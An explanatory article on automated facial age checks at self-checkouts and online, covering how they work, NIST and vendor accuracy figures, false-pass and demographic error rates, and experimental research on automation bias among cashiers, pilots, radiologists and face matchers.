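# Automated age checks on customers and the risk of deferring to the machine's verdict

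## How automated age checks work and where people take part

An automated age check is software that decides, or helps a seller decide, whether a customer is old enough to buy a restricted product or use a restricted service. Many of these systems work from a picture of the customer's face. Supermarkets use them for alcohol sales, some vape shops and casinos have them, and websites use them to keep children away from pornography. They make mistakes, as do the staff they assist or replace. The concern is that people and firms accept a system's answer without checking it, and so fail to catch its mistakes.

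The supermarket Edeka Beckesepp in Waltershofen, a district of Freiburg in Germany, has self-checkouts with a built-in age check. Intel's *German Grocery Store Improves Self-Checkout Experience with AI*, a case study from the company whose processors run them, describes the process. When a customer scans a bottle of wine, the screen offers an anonymous age estimate. If the customer agrees, a camera on top of the terminal photographs the face, and the software estimates an age and compares it with a minimum the store has set. A customer who meets the minimum goes on to pay. The check takes about ten seconds, and the software deletes the image straight after the analysis, according to Diebold Nixdorf's *Vynamic® Smart Vision* (2026), a product card from the maker of the checkout. Staff step in only if the estimate falls short or the customer declines the camera, so a sale can go through without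 any employee considering the customer's age.

### From a face to an age

The age check in that purchase uses facial age estimation. POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology research, divides the technique into three steps. First, a camera captures an image of the face or the user uploads one. Software then converts the image into a numerical representation. Finally, a model trained on faces of known ages uses those numbers to estimate an age or age range. The model infers the age from how other people looked at a given age, without checking any record of the customer's date of birth.

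Unlike age estimation, age verification confirms a person's age against a trusted source, such as a passport or a certified digital credential. Both are forms of age assurance, the term the EDPB (2025), the EU's data protection board, uses for methods that determine a person's age or age group with varying degrees of certainty. Facial recognition is a separate technology that identifies a person by comparing their face with other images in a database. Estimating age from a face requires no such database and does not reveal the person's name.

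Some products combine these techniques. The Swiss company Scandit sells a self-checkout system in which the customer scans a QR code and takes a selfie on their own phone. If the estimated age is high enough, the sale continues. If it isn't, according to invidis' *Self-Checkout-Kassen* (2026), the customer scans an identity document and the software compares its photograph with the selfie, to stop a younger person from using an older person's card. This second stage is verification, since it compares two faces rather than searching a database for a match.

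An estimate can be off by several years, so operators (the businesses that sell the restricted product and use the check) usually set a challenge age above the legal limit. A customer whose estimated age is below the challenge age must show proof. British shops do the same without cameras. Milton Keynes City Council (2026) tells shop staff that the legal limit for alcohol is 18 and that most shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID, a policy called Challenge 25. Operators choose the size of the margin. Florian Jäger, who runs an Edeka supermarket at Stuttgart Airport, told The Retail Optimiser in *Edeka Jäger uses AI from Diebold Nixdorf at self-checkouts* that he had settled on five years above the legal minimum, so the challenge age is 23 for a product with a limit of 18.

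A false pass happens when the system clears a customer who is under the legal age. A needless challenge happens when it demands proof from a customer who is old enough. Neither is the same thing as a bad estimate. Suppose the limit is 18 and the challenge age is 25:

- A 17-year-old whom the software puts at 22 has an estimate five years too high, and still has to show ID.
- The same 17-year-old gets a false pass only if the software puts them at 25 or more, an error of at least eight years.
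- A 22-year-old whose age the software estimates exactly right meets a needless challenge anyway.

Raising the challenge age lets fewer underage customers through, but it also means more customers who are old enough are challenged needlessly. Under Jäger's margin, the 17-year-old passes if the system overestimates their age by six years.

### Who decides

Operators fit people around the software in three main ways.

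| Arrangement | Estimate at or above the challenge age | Estimate below it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory | The cashier decides whether to sell | The device prompts the cashier, who decides whether to ask for proof |
| Clearing | The sale goes ahead without staff | The system calls an employee or holds the sale until the customer shows proof |
| Unstaffed | The customer gets the product or service | The software refuses, or asks for another kind of proof |

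A common advisory device in Britain is MyCheckr, a screen with a camera that sits at the till. Its maker, Innovative Technology (ITL), took part in the nine government-led trials of 2022 that Computer Weekly's *Innovative Technology deploys age estimation tech in shops and pubs* mentions. In a Glasgow convenience store described in The Grocer, the device shows the cashier a red or green light. In Retail Technology Show's *MyCheckr*, ITL promises that "A human makes the final decision" and that the device will relieve that human of "the sole responsibility of deciding when to ask for ID". Both can be true, but the second works against the first, because a cashier who no longer feels responsible for asking has less reason to ask when the light is green.

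Relief for staff is a large part of the appeal. Staff at SPAR Weston Downs had relied on personal judgement for sales of alcohol, tobacco, vapes and lottery tickets, and found it stressful every day, according to ACS's *How MyCheckr Improved SPAR's Age Check Process*. That account is ITL's material, published on the site of a convenience-store trade body. McConvey (2026), in *UK police deploy ITL age estimation devices to help retailers*, reported that the Cumbria and Lancashire police forces were also giving the device to businesses that had already failed a test purchase, in which a young-looking or under-age tester tries to buy a restricted product to see whether staff challenge them.

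A device that only advises staff on a customer's age can become one that approves sales once it is connected to the till. MHouse, which supplies checkout systems to convenience stores, first tried MyCheckr as a standalone unit in Scottish stores. Biometric Update's *Retailers build age checks into checkout systems* reports that staff still had to deal with uncertain results, so the confrontations over ID that managers had complained about continued. MHouse then connected the device to the till. Now an estimate under 25 pauses the sale until the shopper shows ID or a manager overrides the hold, while shoppers estimated to be over 25 pass the age check with no staff interaction. A cashier is still present, but the device's estimate now determines by default whether the sale goes ahead. The connected system was live in two stores by November 2026.

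The self-checkout in Waltershofen is a clearing arrangement from the start, as is the one at a Migrolino convenience store that opened in a Zurich nightlife area in the summer of 2026. Bilanz's *Schneller zum Bier* (2026) reports that customers at the Migrolino store can choose whether the AI or an employee checks their age. The retailer offers this choice in response to privacy concerns, which is reasonable, but it also lets an under-age customer pick whichever checker seems easier to get past.

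At Edeka Jäger, a light flashes on the checkout when the software blocks a purchase, and an employee at one of the staffed tills can authorise the sale from a mobile device. Jäger wants to disrupt the process as little as possible. The employee mostly sees customers whom the software has not cleared. If one of them is old enough, the employee can correct the error in seconds by looking at a card. No light flashes when the software clears an underage customer, so the employee will catch that error only by happening to look across at the right moment.

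Suppliers publish figures for how much of the work these systems do. Scandit claims that its product resolves 80 percent of age checks automatically, according to Biometric Update's *Scandit launches biometric age verification, estimation for retail self-checkouts*. In Biometric Update's *ITL's age estimation headway in Germany proves market, regulatory readiness*, a post that ITL sponsored, one of ITL's German retail customers puts the share at up to 85 percent. Diebold Nixdorf advertises "88 percent successful age estimations", without defining success. The first two figures count checks that finished without an employee, and the third appears to do the same. A system that cleared every customer would score 100 percent on such a count, and none of these figures shows how many of the cleared customers were under age.

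Most online services have no person checking each customer's age. Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, platforms that host pornography or certain other harmful content must use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children out. Ofcom, the regulator, accepts facial age estimation as one method, and POST names Instagram, PlayStation and OnlyFans among the platforms that have deployed it. Where people do scrutinise these checks, they assess the method as a whole, after it is in use. Burt (2026) reported in *Aylo’s device-level age checks may not meet ‘highly-effective’ bar* that in September 2026 Ofcom was investigating whether the device-level checks that the company Aylo uses for Pornhub meet the standard.

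Some designs give the operator very little to check. When Shufti (2026) announced an online age check in November, it said that the user's face never leaves their device and that the business can receive a pass or fail with no other detail. This is good for privacy, but an operator who doubted a pass would have neither the picture nor the estimated age to go on.

German grocers with unstaffed hours have gone the other way. The Waltershofen store has no employees from six in the evening until midnight, and during those hours customers authorise restricted purchases with an ID card. Jäger also switches the face check off at night: beer and wine sit in a locked area that opens to adults who scan an ID card, and he doesn't sell spirits or tobacco. Both shops use the estimate only while there is an employee around to deal with the people it doesn't clear. (Licensing law narrows the options further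 in some places. In England and Wales, for instance, estimation cannot support alcohol sales under the new licensing conditions, according to ACS's *Digital Proof of Age for Alcohol*.)

### Three kinds of deference

A cashier, an appeals clerk or a company board may accept the machine's answer, and each could have consulted quite different evidence instead.

Deference at the till means that a worker accepts a single verdict from the machine. For example, a cashier sells to a customer who looks about fifteen because the light is green. The cashier has better evidence available, from looking at the customer and asking for ID. But store managers told ITL that requests for ID could lead to confrontations, especially for younger or less experienced staff, so a green light is a welcome excuse not to ask.

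When somebody contests a verdict, the reviewer may defer to the machine and simply confirm it. POST notes that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has warned that facial age estimation carries risks to fairness unless users can challenge decisions. The value of an appeal depends on what the reviewer can see. A shopper who objects to being asked for proof of age needlessly can show a driving licence, which is new evidence and settles the matter. An online reviewer who has only the original selfie and the software's estimate has little basis for disagreeing. Appeals also miss false passes, because a child who gets one has no reason to complain.

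A firm defers to its supplier when it accepts what the supplier claims about the technology. Those claims can pass through several companies. Diebold Nixdorf's system at Edeka Jäger contains an age check from another company, Yoti, according to Biometric Update's *EDEKA Jaeger adds another automated store with age verification Germany*. Intel states in its case study of the Waltershofen store that the algorithm "is accurate to 2.19 years", and adds in a footnote that it does not control or audit third-party data. A grocer can't easily audit it either. Jäger finds from experience that the results are right to within two years, but a shop never learns the true ages of the customers the software clears if it doesn't ask them for proof. He also accepts that "the retailer is ultimately liable". A firm that trusts a wrong accuracy figure may set its challenge age too low for every sale it makes,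 which can do more damage than the one bad sale that results when a cashier trusts a wrong verdict.

### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the concern runs like this:

1. The machine's verdict is sometimes wrong.
2. The people and firms who use it accept the verdict without checking it.
3. Outcomes are therefore worse than they could be.
4. Safeguards can restore a real check.

If all four hold, operators should stop relying on the verdict alone and adopt the safeguards. The premises are not equally secure.

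Hardly anybody, suppliers included, disputes that age estimates contain errors, since a challenge age would be pointless if they were exact. It is still unclear how often the errors are large enough to matter and whom they affect, and laboratory figures may not settle this. Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* points out that an algorithm that does well on passport-style photographs can behave differently on a store camera mounted at an angle.

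The second premise means different things in different arrangements. In a clearing or unstaffed system, it is true by design of every customer the software passes, because the operator bought the system so that nobody would have to look. In an advisory system, it is a psychological claim that experiments can test: that cashiers show automation bias, giving an automated output more weight than its reliability warrants instead of looking for evidence themselves. Accepting an output unchecked is not a fault in itself, as when a cashier trusts the till to add up the bill.

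The third premise is the weakest part of the argument, because whether an outcome is "worse" depends on what it is compared with. If cashiers working alone miss more under-age customers than the device does, a shop whose staff always follow the device will sell less alcohol to children than it did before. The premise would then hold only in a weaker form, that staff and device together might do better still. The police forces in Cumbria and Lancashire are in effect assuming that the device is an improvement in shops that have failed a test purchase.

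Fourth, a safeguard has to be compatible with operators' reason for buying the system, which ITL's business manager says is mainly to save costs. Diebold Nixdorf estimates that around 22 percent of transactions need an age check, that a manual check often takes up to two minutes, and that automation has helped to save more than 650 hours of staff time. Requiring an employee to also look at every customer the software clears would lose most of that saving. A safeguard that operators will keep up probably has to involve checking a sample of customers or the performance of the system as a whole. It also has to use evidence other than the photographs, because the software has already deleted them.

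## What an age estimate establishes near the legal limit

The 2.19 years that Intel quotes for the age check in Waltershofen is presumably a mean absolute error (MAE), the usual summary of an age estimator's accuracy. To calculate it, a tester runs the software on photographs of people whose ages are on record. For each photograph the tester takes the gap between estimated and actual age, ignoring whether the estimate was too high or too low, and then averages the gaps:

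$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\hat{a}_k-a_k\right|$$

Here $a_k$ is the actual age of the person in photograph $k$, $\hat{a}_k$ is the estimate, and $N$ is the number of photographs.

A seller needs to know how often the software puts a 17-year-old at or above the challenge age. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* points out that the MAE treats a 17-year-old estimated at 14 the same as one estimated at 20, though only an overestimate can lead to an illegal sale. The MAE also doesn't show how many errors are very large, and only a very large error would put a 17-year-old's estimate above 25. For these reasons, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, consider the MAE the wrong measure for deciding whether somebody is above an age limit. They run the main independent tests of age estimation, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology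 (NIST).

### From an average error to a false pass

Getting from the average to a false-pass rate takes an assumption about how the errors spread. POST, citing Home Office guidance, puts the MAE of the best systems at around 2.5 years for people aged 16 to 18. Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that the software guesses too high as often as too low. The standard deviation of the errors is then the MAE multiplied by √(π/2), or about 3.1 years. For a customer who turns 17 today, the chances of a pass are:

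| Challenge age | Distance from 17, in standard deviations | Chance of a false pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 0.32 | 37% |
| 21 | 1.28 | 10% |
| 23 (Jäger's setting) | 1.91 | 2.8% |
| 25 | 2.55 | 0.5% |

Without a margin, the software would clear more than a third of these customers. With a seven-year margin, which sets the challenge age at 25, it would clear about 0.5 percent, but this result depends heavily on the mean absolute error (MAE). Doubling the MAE from 2.5 to 5 years would raise the false-pass rate twentyfold, to 10 percent.

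Some recent average errors are much lower than 2.5 years. Biometric Update reports that in NIST's results of 6 November 2026, the best algorithm for ages 13 to 17 had an MAE of 1.45 years on visa photographs. On the same assumptions, fewer than one in 100,000 customers aged exactly 17 would get past a challenge age of 25, but measured false-pass rates are far higher.

### What the independent tests found

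NIST tests developers' algorithms on about 11 million US government photographs from visa applications, arrests, immigration interviews and border crossings. The submitted algorithms are prototypes and may differ from the products on sale. In the August 2025 edition, Hanaoka and colleagues report false passes on the immigration-office photographs, which have controlled lighting and a plain background. At a challenge age of 25, the best of 33 algorithms cleared 1.9 percent of 17-year-olds and the worst cleared 52 percent. By 15 May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7 percent, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. If that figure is also for 17-year-olds, as it presumably is, the best result had hardly changed in nine months.

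Three of the 33 algorithms, from Cognitec, Innovatrics and the Czech Technical University, had the same MAE as the worked example, 2.5 years, for people aged 18 to 24 on these photographs. They cleared 2.7, 5.5 and 6.4 percent of 17-year-olds. The bell curve predicts 0.5 percent, or 0.8 percent if the typical 17-year-old is seventeen and a half. So the prediction was too low by a factor of at least three, and the share cleared varied by more than a factor of two among algorithms with the same average error. In February 2026, an algorithm from the American company ROC had one of the ten lowest MAEs for most demographic groups but ranked 25th on false positives for ages 17 to 22, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

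One reason for the gap is bias towards the middle of the age range. Biometric Update found that algorithms generally overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people. Two of the most accurate algorithms, from ROC and Yoti, markedly overestimated teenagers' ages. Training an algorithm to minimise its average error tends to produce this bias, because when a face is ambiguous, a guess nearer the middle is less wrong on average. If the software in the worked example guessed one year too high on average for 17-year-olds, with the same spread, false passes at a threshold of 25 would rise from 0.5 to 1.3 percent.

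Very large errors are also more common than a normal distribution would predict. Regula's algorithm had an MAE of 2.2 years on the office photographs. If its errors were normally distributed, the absolute errors would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 years, but NIST measured 2.1. The extra spread comes from faces with very inaccurate estimates, which are the ones that matter at a challenge age of 25.

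### Whose age the software gets wrong

Some of the large errors are more common in particular groups. Thirty of the 33 algorithms wrongly passed girls aged 14 to 17 more often than boys. Yoti's newest entry in that edition had a false pass rate of 5.6 percent for girls and 0.8 percent for boys.

NIST also breaks the results down by region of birth, as a stand-in for ethnicity. One Innovatrics algorithm cleared 4.8 percent of 17-year-olds on average, but it cleared 17 percent of the girls born in East Africa and only 2 percent of those born in Eastern Europe. The samples are small (the East African figure has a margin of four points either way), but Biometric Update found the same pattern across the leading algorithms, which tend to overestimate the ages of East African subjects. By contrast, only about half of 24-year-old women from Eastern Europe passed at a challenge age of 25, the lowest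 share of any group, so they have to show ID more often than other women their age.

In a white paper on its own product, Yoti (2025) measures fairness by skin tone and reports "no discernible bias", because its software correctly put 99.6 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds with the lightest skin under 21 and 98.9 percent of those with the darkest. The software therefore wrongly put 0.4 percent of the first group and 1.1 percent of the second at 21 or over. Both error rates are low, but the rate for the darker-skinned group is nearly three times as high. A 2026 government study that POST cites attributes much of the remaining inaccuracy and unfairness to a shortage of good, representative data, and expresses doubt that the market will fix it unaided.

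### Better photographs, better figures

The accuracy of an age estimate depends about as much on the photograph as on the face. According to NIST's *innovatrics_003* (2026), a results page for a single algorithm, border photographs come from a webcam that an officer points at the traveller, and they often have turned heads and poor light from the front. These conditions are closer to those at a self-checkout than the conditions in an immigration office are. For 18- to 24-year-olds, the mean absolute error of Yoti's newest entry was 2.4 years on arrest photographs, 3.3 on office photographs and 4.3 on border photographs. The Innovatrics algorithm's error rose only from 1.9 to 2.4 years, so a buyer can reduce this problem by choosing the algorithm carefully.

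Suppliers' own figures tend to come from favourable photographs. Yoti, whose age check runs in the checkouts at Edeka Jäger, reported in July 2025 that the check wrongly clears 0.1 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25. That month, Yoti also submitted its latest model to NIST. In NIST's test on office photographs, the model cleared 6.7 percent of 17-year-olds.

Part of the difference comes from the ages in the sample, since 13-year-olds are easier to recognise as underage than 17-year-olds. But on NIST's photographs, the Yoti model cleared 1.0 percent even of 14-year-olds, ten times the rate Yoti reports for its whole group.

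Yoti attributes the gap to the images. It trains and tests mainly on closely cropped phone selfies, which have more than six times as many pixels as NIST's office photographs, and its capture software checks the light and the pose. That is a fair defence for online services, where most customers use a phone. In Yoti's own comparison, holding false passes among 17-year-olds to 1 percent requires a challenge age of 23 on Yoti's images, 28 on NIST's arrest photographs and 32 on the office photographs. A grocer with a camera on top of a checkout doesn't know which of the three applies. Yoti also makes a lighter model for self-checkouts and vending machines with little computing power, so the grocer needs to ask which model the published figures describe.

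### What a higher challenge age costs

The table uses figures from the August 2025 edition to show how three more years of margin change the results on NIST's office photographs. The adults are aged 18 to 71, and each year of age has equal weight. The last row is a calculation for hypothetical software that always gets the age right.

| Developer | 17-year-olds cleared at 25 | 17-year-olds cleared at 28 | Adults challenged at 25 | Adults challenged at 28 |
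| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idemia | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Regula | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Yoti | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| Neurotechnology | 16.9% | 2.7% | 14.0% | 26.3% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 52.2% | 26.3% | 4.8% | 10.7% |
| Perfect estimates | 0% | 0% | 13.0% | 18.5% |

Raising the threshold from 25 to 28 cuts false passes by well over half for most of these systems, and leads to challenges for about 6 more adults in every 100. A shop near a university or in a nightlife district would challenge many more, since its customers are younger. With the best algorithms, almost all needless challenges result from the margin between the legal limit and the threshold. At a threshold of 25, that margin covers ages 18 to 24, which make up 7 of the 54 years in the sample, or the 13.0 percent in the last row.

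Yoti and Hangzhuo AIlu challenge fewer adults than perfect estimates would because they estimate that many people in their early twenties are 25 or over. This overestimation also lets 17-year-olds through.

Where the legal limit is 21, as it is for alcohol in most of the United States, a challenge age of 25 leaves much less room for error. Biometric Update reports that Regula wrongly passes 12.0 percent of 20-year-olds at that setting, and a newer Yoti algorithm 16.4 percent. With a challenge age of 28, the rates fall to 3.1 and 3.7 percent.

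### Failures that the accuracy tables leave out

NIST scores one estimate per stored photograph, but at a checkout the estimate can change as the customer moves. Hanaoka and colleagues tested the algorithms on photographs that the artist Noah Kalina took of himself daily, in the same pose and with the same camera for years at a time. The estimates changed by an average of one to three years from one photograph to the next, depending on the algorithm. In a one-minute video of one of the researchers, the estimates fluctuated when he talked, smiled or frowned, and they tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses. A 17-year-old whom the software rejects could therefore put on glasses and try again, unless the system limits the number of attempts. NIST doesn't measure how repeated attempts affect the false-pass rate.

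Light and camera position vary from shop to shop. A checkout beside a window gets strong backlight at certain hours, and a camera positioned for an average adult captures a tall customer or a wheelchair user at an angle. These conditions can change after installation even if the software stays the same, so a test on installation day doesn't cover later changes.

Spoofing means deceiving the camera, for example with a photograph of an adult, a mask or a manipulated video. Suppliers counter it with liveness detection, software that checks whether a living person is in front of the camera. NIST's age tests exclude disguises, cosmetics and all other spoofing, so the false-pass rates above describe 17-year-olds who aren't trying to look older. Yoti, a supplier, calls its own system "very hard to 'fool'". The simplest trick is to have an older friend look into the camera, which needs no equipment.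 Liveness detection can't stop that, because the friend is a living person. An employee nearby might notice, but an online service has no employee watching.

The operator can also get the settings wrong. German law allows 16-year-olds to buy beer and wine but sets the limit for spirits at 18. With Jäger's margin of five years, the challenge ages would be 21 and 23. If a checkout applied the beer setting to a bottle of vodka, the chance of a false pass for the 17-year-old in the worked example would rise from 2.8 to 10 percent, even if the algorithm worked correctly. A UK supermarket trial had a settings fault, and testing the algorithm alone would not catch this kind of error.

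### What a bare pass conceals

A cashier who sees a green light can't know whether the software estimated the customer's age at 25 or 45, how good the picture was, or which challenge age the device applied. Experience won't reveal much either, because passes are nearly always right even when the system is bad. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 customers are 17 years old and the rest are adults spread evenly from 18 to 71. At a challenge age of 25, the Hangzhuo AIlu algorithm would clear about 904 of the adults and 26 of the 17-year-olds. In that case, 97 percent of the passes would be correct even though more than half of the under-age customers got through. That percentage is high mostly because most customers are adults, so it is weak evidence that the green light is reliable.

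Instead of a green light, the device could show an estimate with its uncertainty, such as "26, probably between 20 and 32". The cashier could then ask a customer estimated at 26 for ID and serve one estimated at 45, but the manager could get the same result by setting a higher challenge age in the software. Showing the estimate helps when the cashier combines it with evidence the software didn't use, such as a school uniform or a group of teenagers waiting by the door. It can also mislead the cashier, because a 17-year-old estimated at 33 would be shown with a range of 27 to 39, which looks like better grounds for a sale than a green light alone.

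A range that reflects the real uncertainty is also hard to produce. The software could base it on how much the estimate changes from one video frame to the next, which would catch a blurred or badly lit picture but miss people who consistently look older than they are. Nearly all the estimates for Kalina were too high, typically by around five years, so a range built from their variation could be centred on the wrong age. A range based on test results would have to come from people and pictures like those in the shop, because errors differ by sex, region of birth and camera, and an overall average can be far off. NIST's tests don't involve cashiers, so they can't show whether cashiers would use a range sensibly.

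The case for giving the detail to the firm is stronger. A log of estimated ages and the challenge age applied to each sale, without photographs, would reveal the vodka sold at the beer setting. A manager could also count the passes just above the challenge age and work out how many more challenges raising that age by a year would bring. The log wouldn't identify the under-age customers among those passes, because it wouldn't contain true ages. Keeping it would reduce customers' privacy, a problem that a bare pass or fail like Shufti's avoids. But withholding the estimated age doesn't make the check more accurate. When NIST tested functions built to return only a yes or no, they did no better than an age estimate compared with a threshold.

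## Automation bias: what it is and what experiments have measured

When an age-check device only advises, the cashier still decides every sale, but she may accept the device's verdict without checking it. Psychologists have studied versions of this problem for decades, using flight simulators, medical images and pairs of faces.

Automation bias is excessive reliance on an automated output. In *Automation Bias*, a study of professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe how people can use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the idea to organisations as well as individuals, so it also covers a grocer who keeps relying on a supplier's accuracy figure after seeing evidence against it.

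The bias leads to omission errors and commission errors. The table defines both, along with some behaviour that looks much the same to a customer.

| | What happens | Example at the till |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission error | A person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it | An employee minding six self-checkouts takes no notice of a 16-year-old with a bottle of wine, because no light has flashed |
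| Commission error | A person acts on a wrong output despite available evidence against it | A cashier sells cider to a boy in school uniform because the light is green |
| Complacency | A person monitors a system too little because it usually works | After months without trouble, nobody notices that a display stand blocks half of the camera's view |
| Warranted trust | A person relies on an output about as much as its reliability justifies | A cashier serves a grey-haired customer on a green light without a second look |
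| Avoiding an argument | A person doubts the output but uses it as an excuse | A cashier thinks a customer is about 16, but the green light spares her a row over ID |
| Avoiding blame | A person doubts the output but lets it carry the responsibility | A cashier has doubts, but expects the manager to blame the device if the sale turns out to be illegal |

A cashier can use a green light to avoid an argument without overrating the device, and may even be certain that it is wrong. Some shops presumably buy ITL's device for this purpose, since ITL advertises relief from responsibility. Teaching staff how often the software makes mistakes would not change this motive. The experiments described below don't measure it, because no participant risked an argument by disagreeing with a computer.

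### How much trust is too much

Anyone who wants to measure automation bias needs a standard for how much trust a machine's reliability justifies. Suppose that a cashier and a device both judge whether a customer is over 25. The cashier is right with probability $p_c$, the device is right with probability $p_d$, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the odds that it is the device are

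$$\frac{p_d\,(1-p_c)}{p_c\,(1-p_d)}$$

If the cashier is right 75 percent of the time and the device 95 percent, the odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of the device when they disagree. But 75 percent is her average over all customers. When a customer looks about fifteen, her judgement that he is under 25 might be right 99 times in 100, and then the odds are about 5 to 1 against the device. A cashier who weighed the evidence perfectly would therefore accept most green lights and reject a few.

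She would still make an illegal sale whenever the device wrongly passed an underage customer who also looked old enough to her. Such a sale is a mistake but not a sign of bias. Many experiments count how often people accept a wrong answer, so their counts include both biased and reasonable acceptance.

Unlike most participants in these experiments, a cashier can also ask for proof of age. Odds of 6 to 1 in favour of the device still leave about a 14 percent chance that it is wrong, and looking at a card takes seconds. Not asking can therefore be a mistake even when she is right to trust the device more than her own eyes.

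### Flight simulators and hospitals

The founding experiment, reported in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), gave student volunteers a simulated flight task. Half had a computer that monitored the systems and recommended decisions, and the other half had only the flight instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it outperformed those who had it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) puts the number of students at 80 and describes the aided students' response rates as not even close to those of the others.

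Whether that result is a case for removing the computer depends on which moments of the flight one looks at. *Automation*, a report on a similar comparison, describes how people handled identical events with and without an aid. The aid modestly improved performance on events where it made no error, but when it failed to flag something, people missed problems that those without an aid caught. The report concludes that omission errors come from having the aid, not merely from a general tendency to be complacent. In a shop, a cashier with a device may therefore catch fewer of the children it wrongly clears than she would have caught alone, even if she catches more under-age customers in total.

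Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and proposed an explanation based on attention for why people miss problems in plain sight. Complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A cashier has to scan goods, take payment and watch a queue, while the automated age check seems to need no attention.

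A later medical paper, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, reports that clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. The effect is reportedly strongest when the system classifies a case as normal. A green light similarly signals to the cashier that there is nothing to look into.

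People are less prone to the bias when they are confident in their own decisions, according to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, which cites the 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, among other work. PSQH also reports that people are less likely to question a system they perceive as reliable at least 70 percent of the time. An age check easily exceeds that threshold. In the earlier example of 1,000 customers, even a bad algorithm was right on 97 percent of its passes.

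*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effects, a mammography study that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, and were shown a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

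| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures overstate the harm of bad advice because the comparison is with images that came with a correct suggestion, so part of each gap is the benefit of good advice. Measuring the harm alone would require a comparison with radiologists working unaided. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep using a product that was wrong on 12 of 40 images.

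Evidence from patient care suggests a smaller effect. In a study that *Black Box Warning* cites, software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from patients' heart traces. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of the patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. The clinicians caught far more of the errors than the radiologists did, but a check that misses one error in four is still weak. The problem also occurs with newer systems. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias when they used a large language model for diagnosis, even when its advice was wrong.

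### Faces with an answer attached

Judging faces is closer to the cashier's task. Most of the research asks people to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Passport officers and cashiers make the same kind of judgment when they compare a person with an ID photo. People commonly get 20 to 30 percent of pairs wrong when they don't know the faces.

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces already labelled "same" or "different", as though by face recognition software. In three experiments, people were less accurate when the label was wrong. Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the label might draw attention away from the faces.

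Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested that explanation. They gave paper booklets with 12 difficult pairs of faces to 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of the 343 who had recognised some celebrities correctly. One group saw no labels, another saw labels that supposedly came from a computer, and a third saw labels that supposedly came from a person. "Same person" labels had a green background and "different people" labels had an orange one. For each pair, half of the labelled volunteers saw "same person" and half saw "different people", so the labels were right half the time and gave no information about the correct answer.

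| | No label | "Same person" | "Different people" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different people wrongly judged the same | 19% | 25% | 17% |
| Same person correctly judged the same | 70% | 72% | 66% |

To find out what the labels had changed, the researchers used signal detection theory. It assumes that a pair of faces produces an impression of similarity in the viewer's mind, and that the viewer answers "same" if the impression is strong enough. Two numbers then describe the viewer:

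$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

$H$ is the share of same-person pairs that the viewer judges to be the same person, and $F$ is the share of different-people pairs that the viewer judges to be the same person. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the viewer tells the two kinds of pair apart. The criterion, $c$, measures how much similarity the viewer needs to see before answering "same".

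The volunteers saw the faces about equally well with or without a label. Their sensitivity was 1.24 with a "same" label, 1.38 with a "different" label and 1.39 without one, and the margins of error overlap. Sensitivity should have fallen if the labels had distracted people from the faces. The labels did shift the criterion, from 0.27 with a "different" label to 0.05 with a "same" label, which means the volunteers needed less similarity to say "same" when the label was also "same".

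If cashiers react similarly, a green light makes a customer's face seem no older, but the cashier accepts a younger-looking face than she otherwise would. Reminding her to look carefully might then achieve little. (The attention explanation may still hold in a busy shop. The volunteers had a booklet, no time limit and nothing else to do.)

In Maryland, a "same" label raised the rate of wrong matches by six percentage points over no label, a modest effect compared with the gaps of up to 60 points in the mammography experiment. The labels swayed people just as much when they were attributed to another person, although volunteers said more often that they distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's. Part of what researchers measure as automation bias may therefore be an ordinary response to a second opinion. In an age check, a colleague's opinion that a customer is old enough might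 influence staff as much as the machine's verdict.

People defer more to an algorithm when the judgement is difficult. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the algorithm's answer when the faces wore masks. At a till, the customers whose age is difficult to judge are those in their late teens and early twenties, where a wrong answer matters most.

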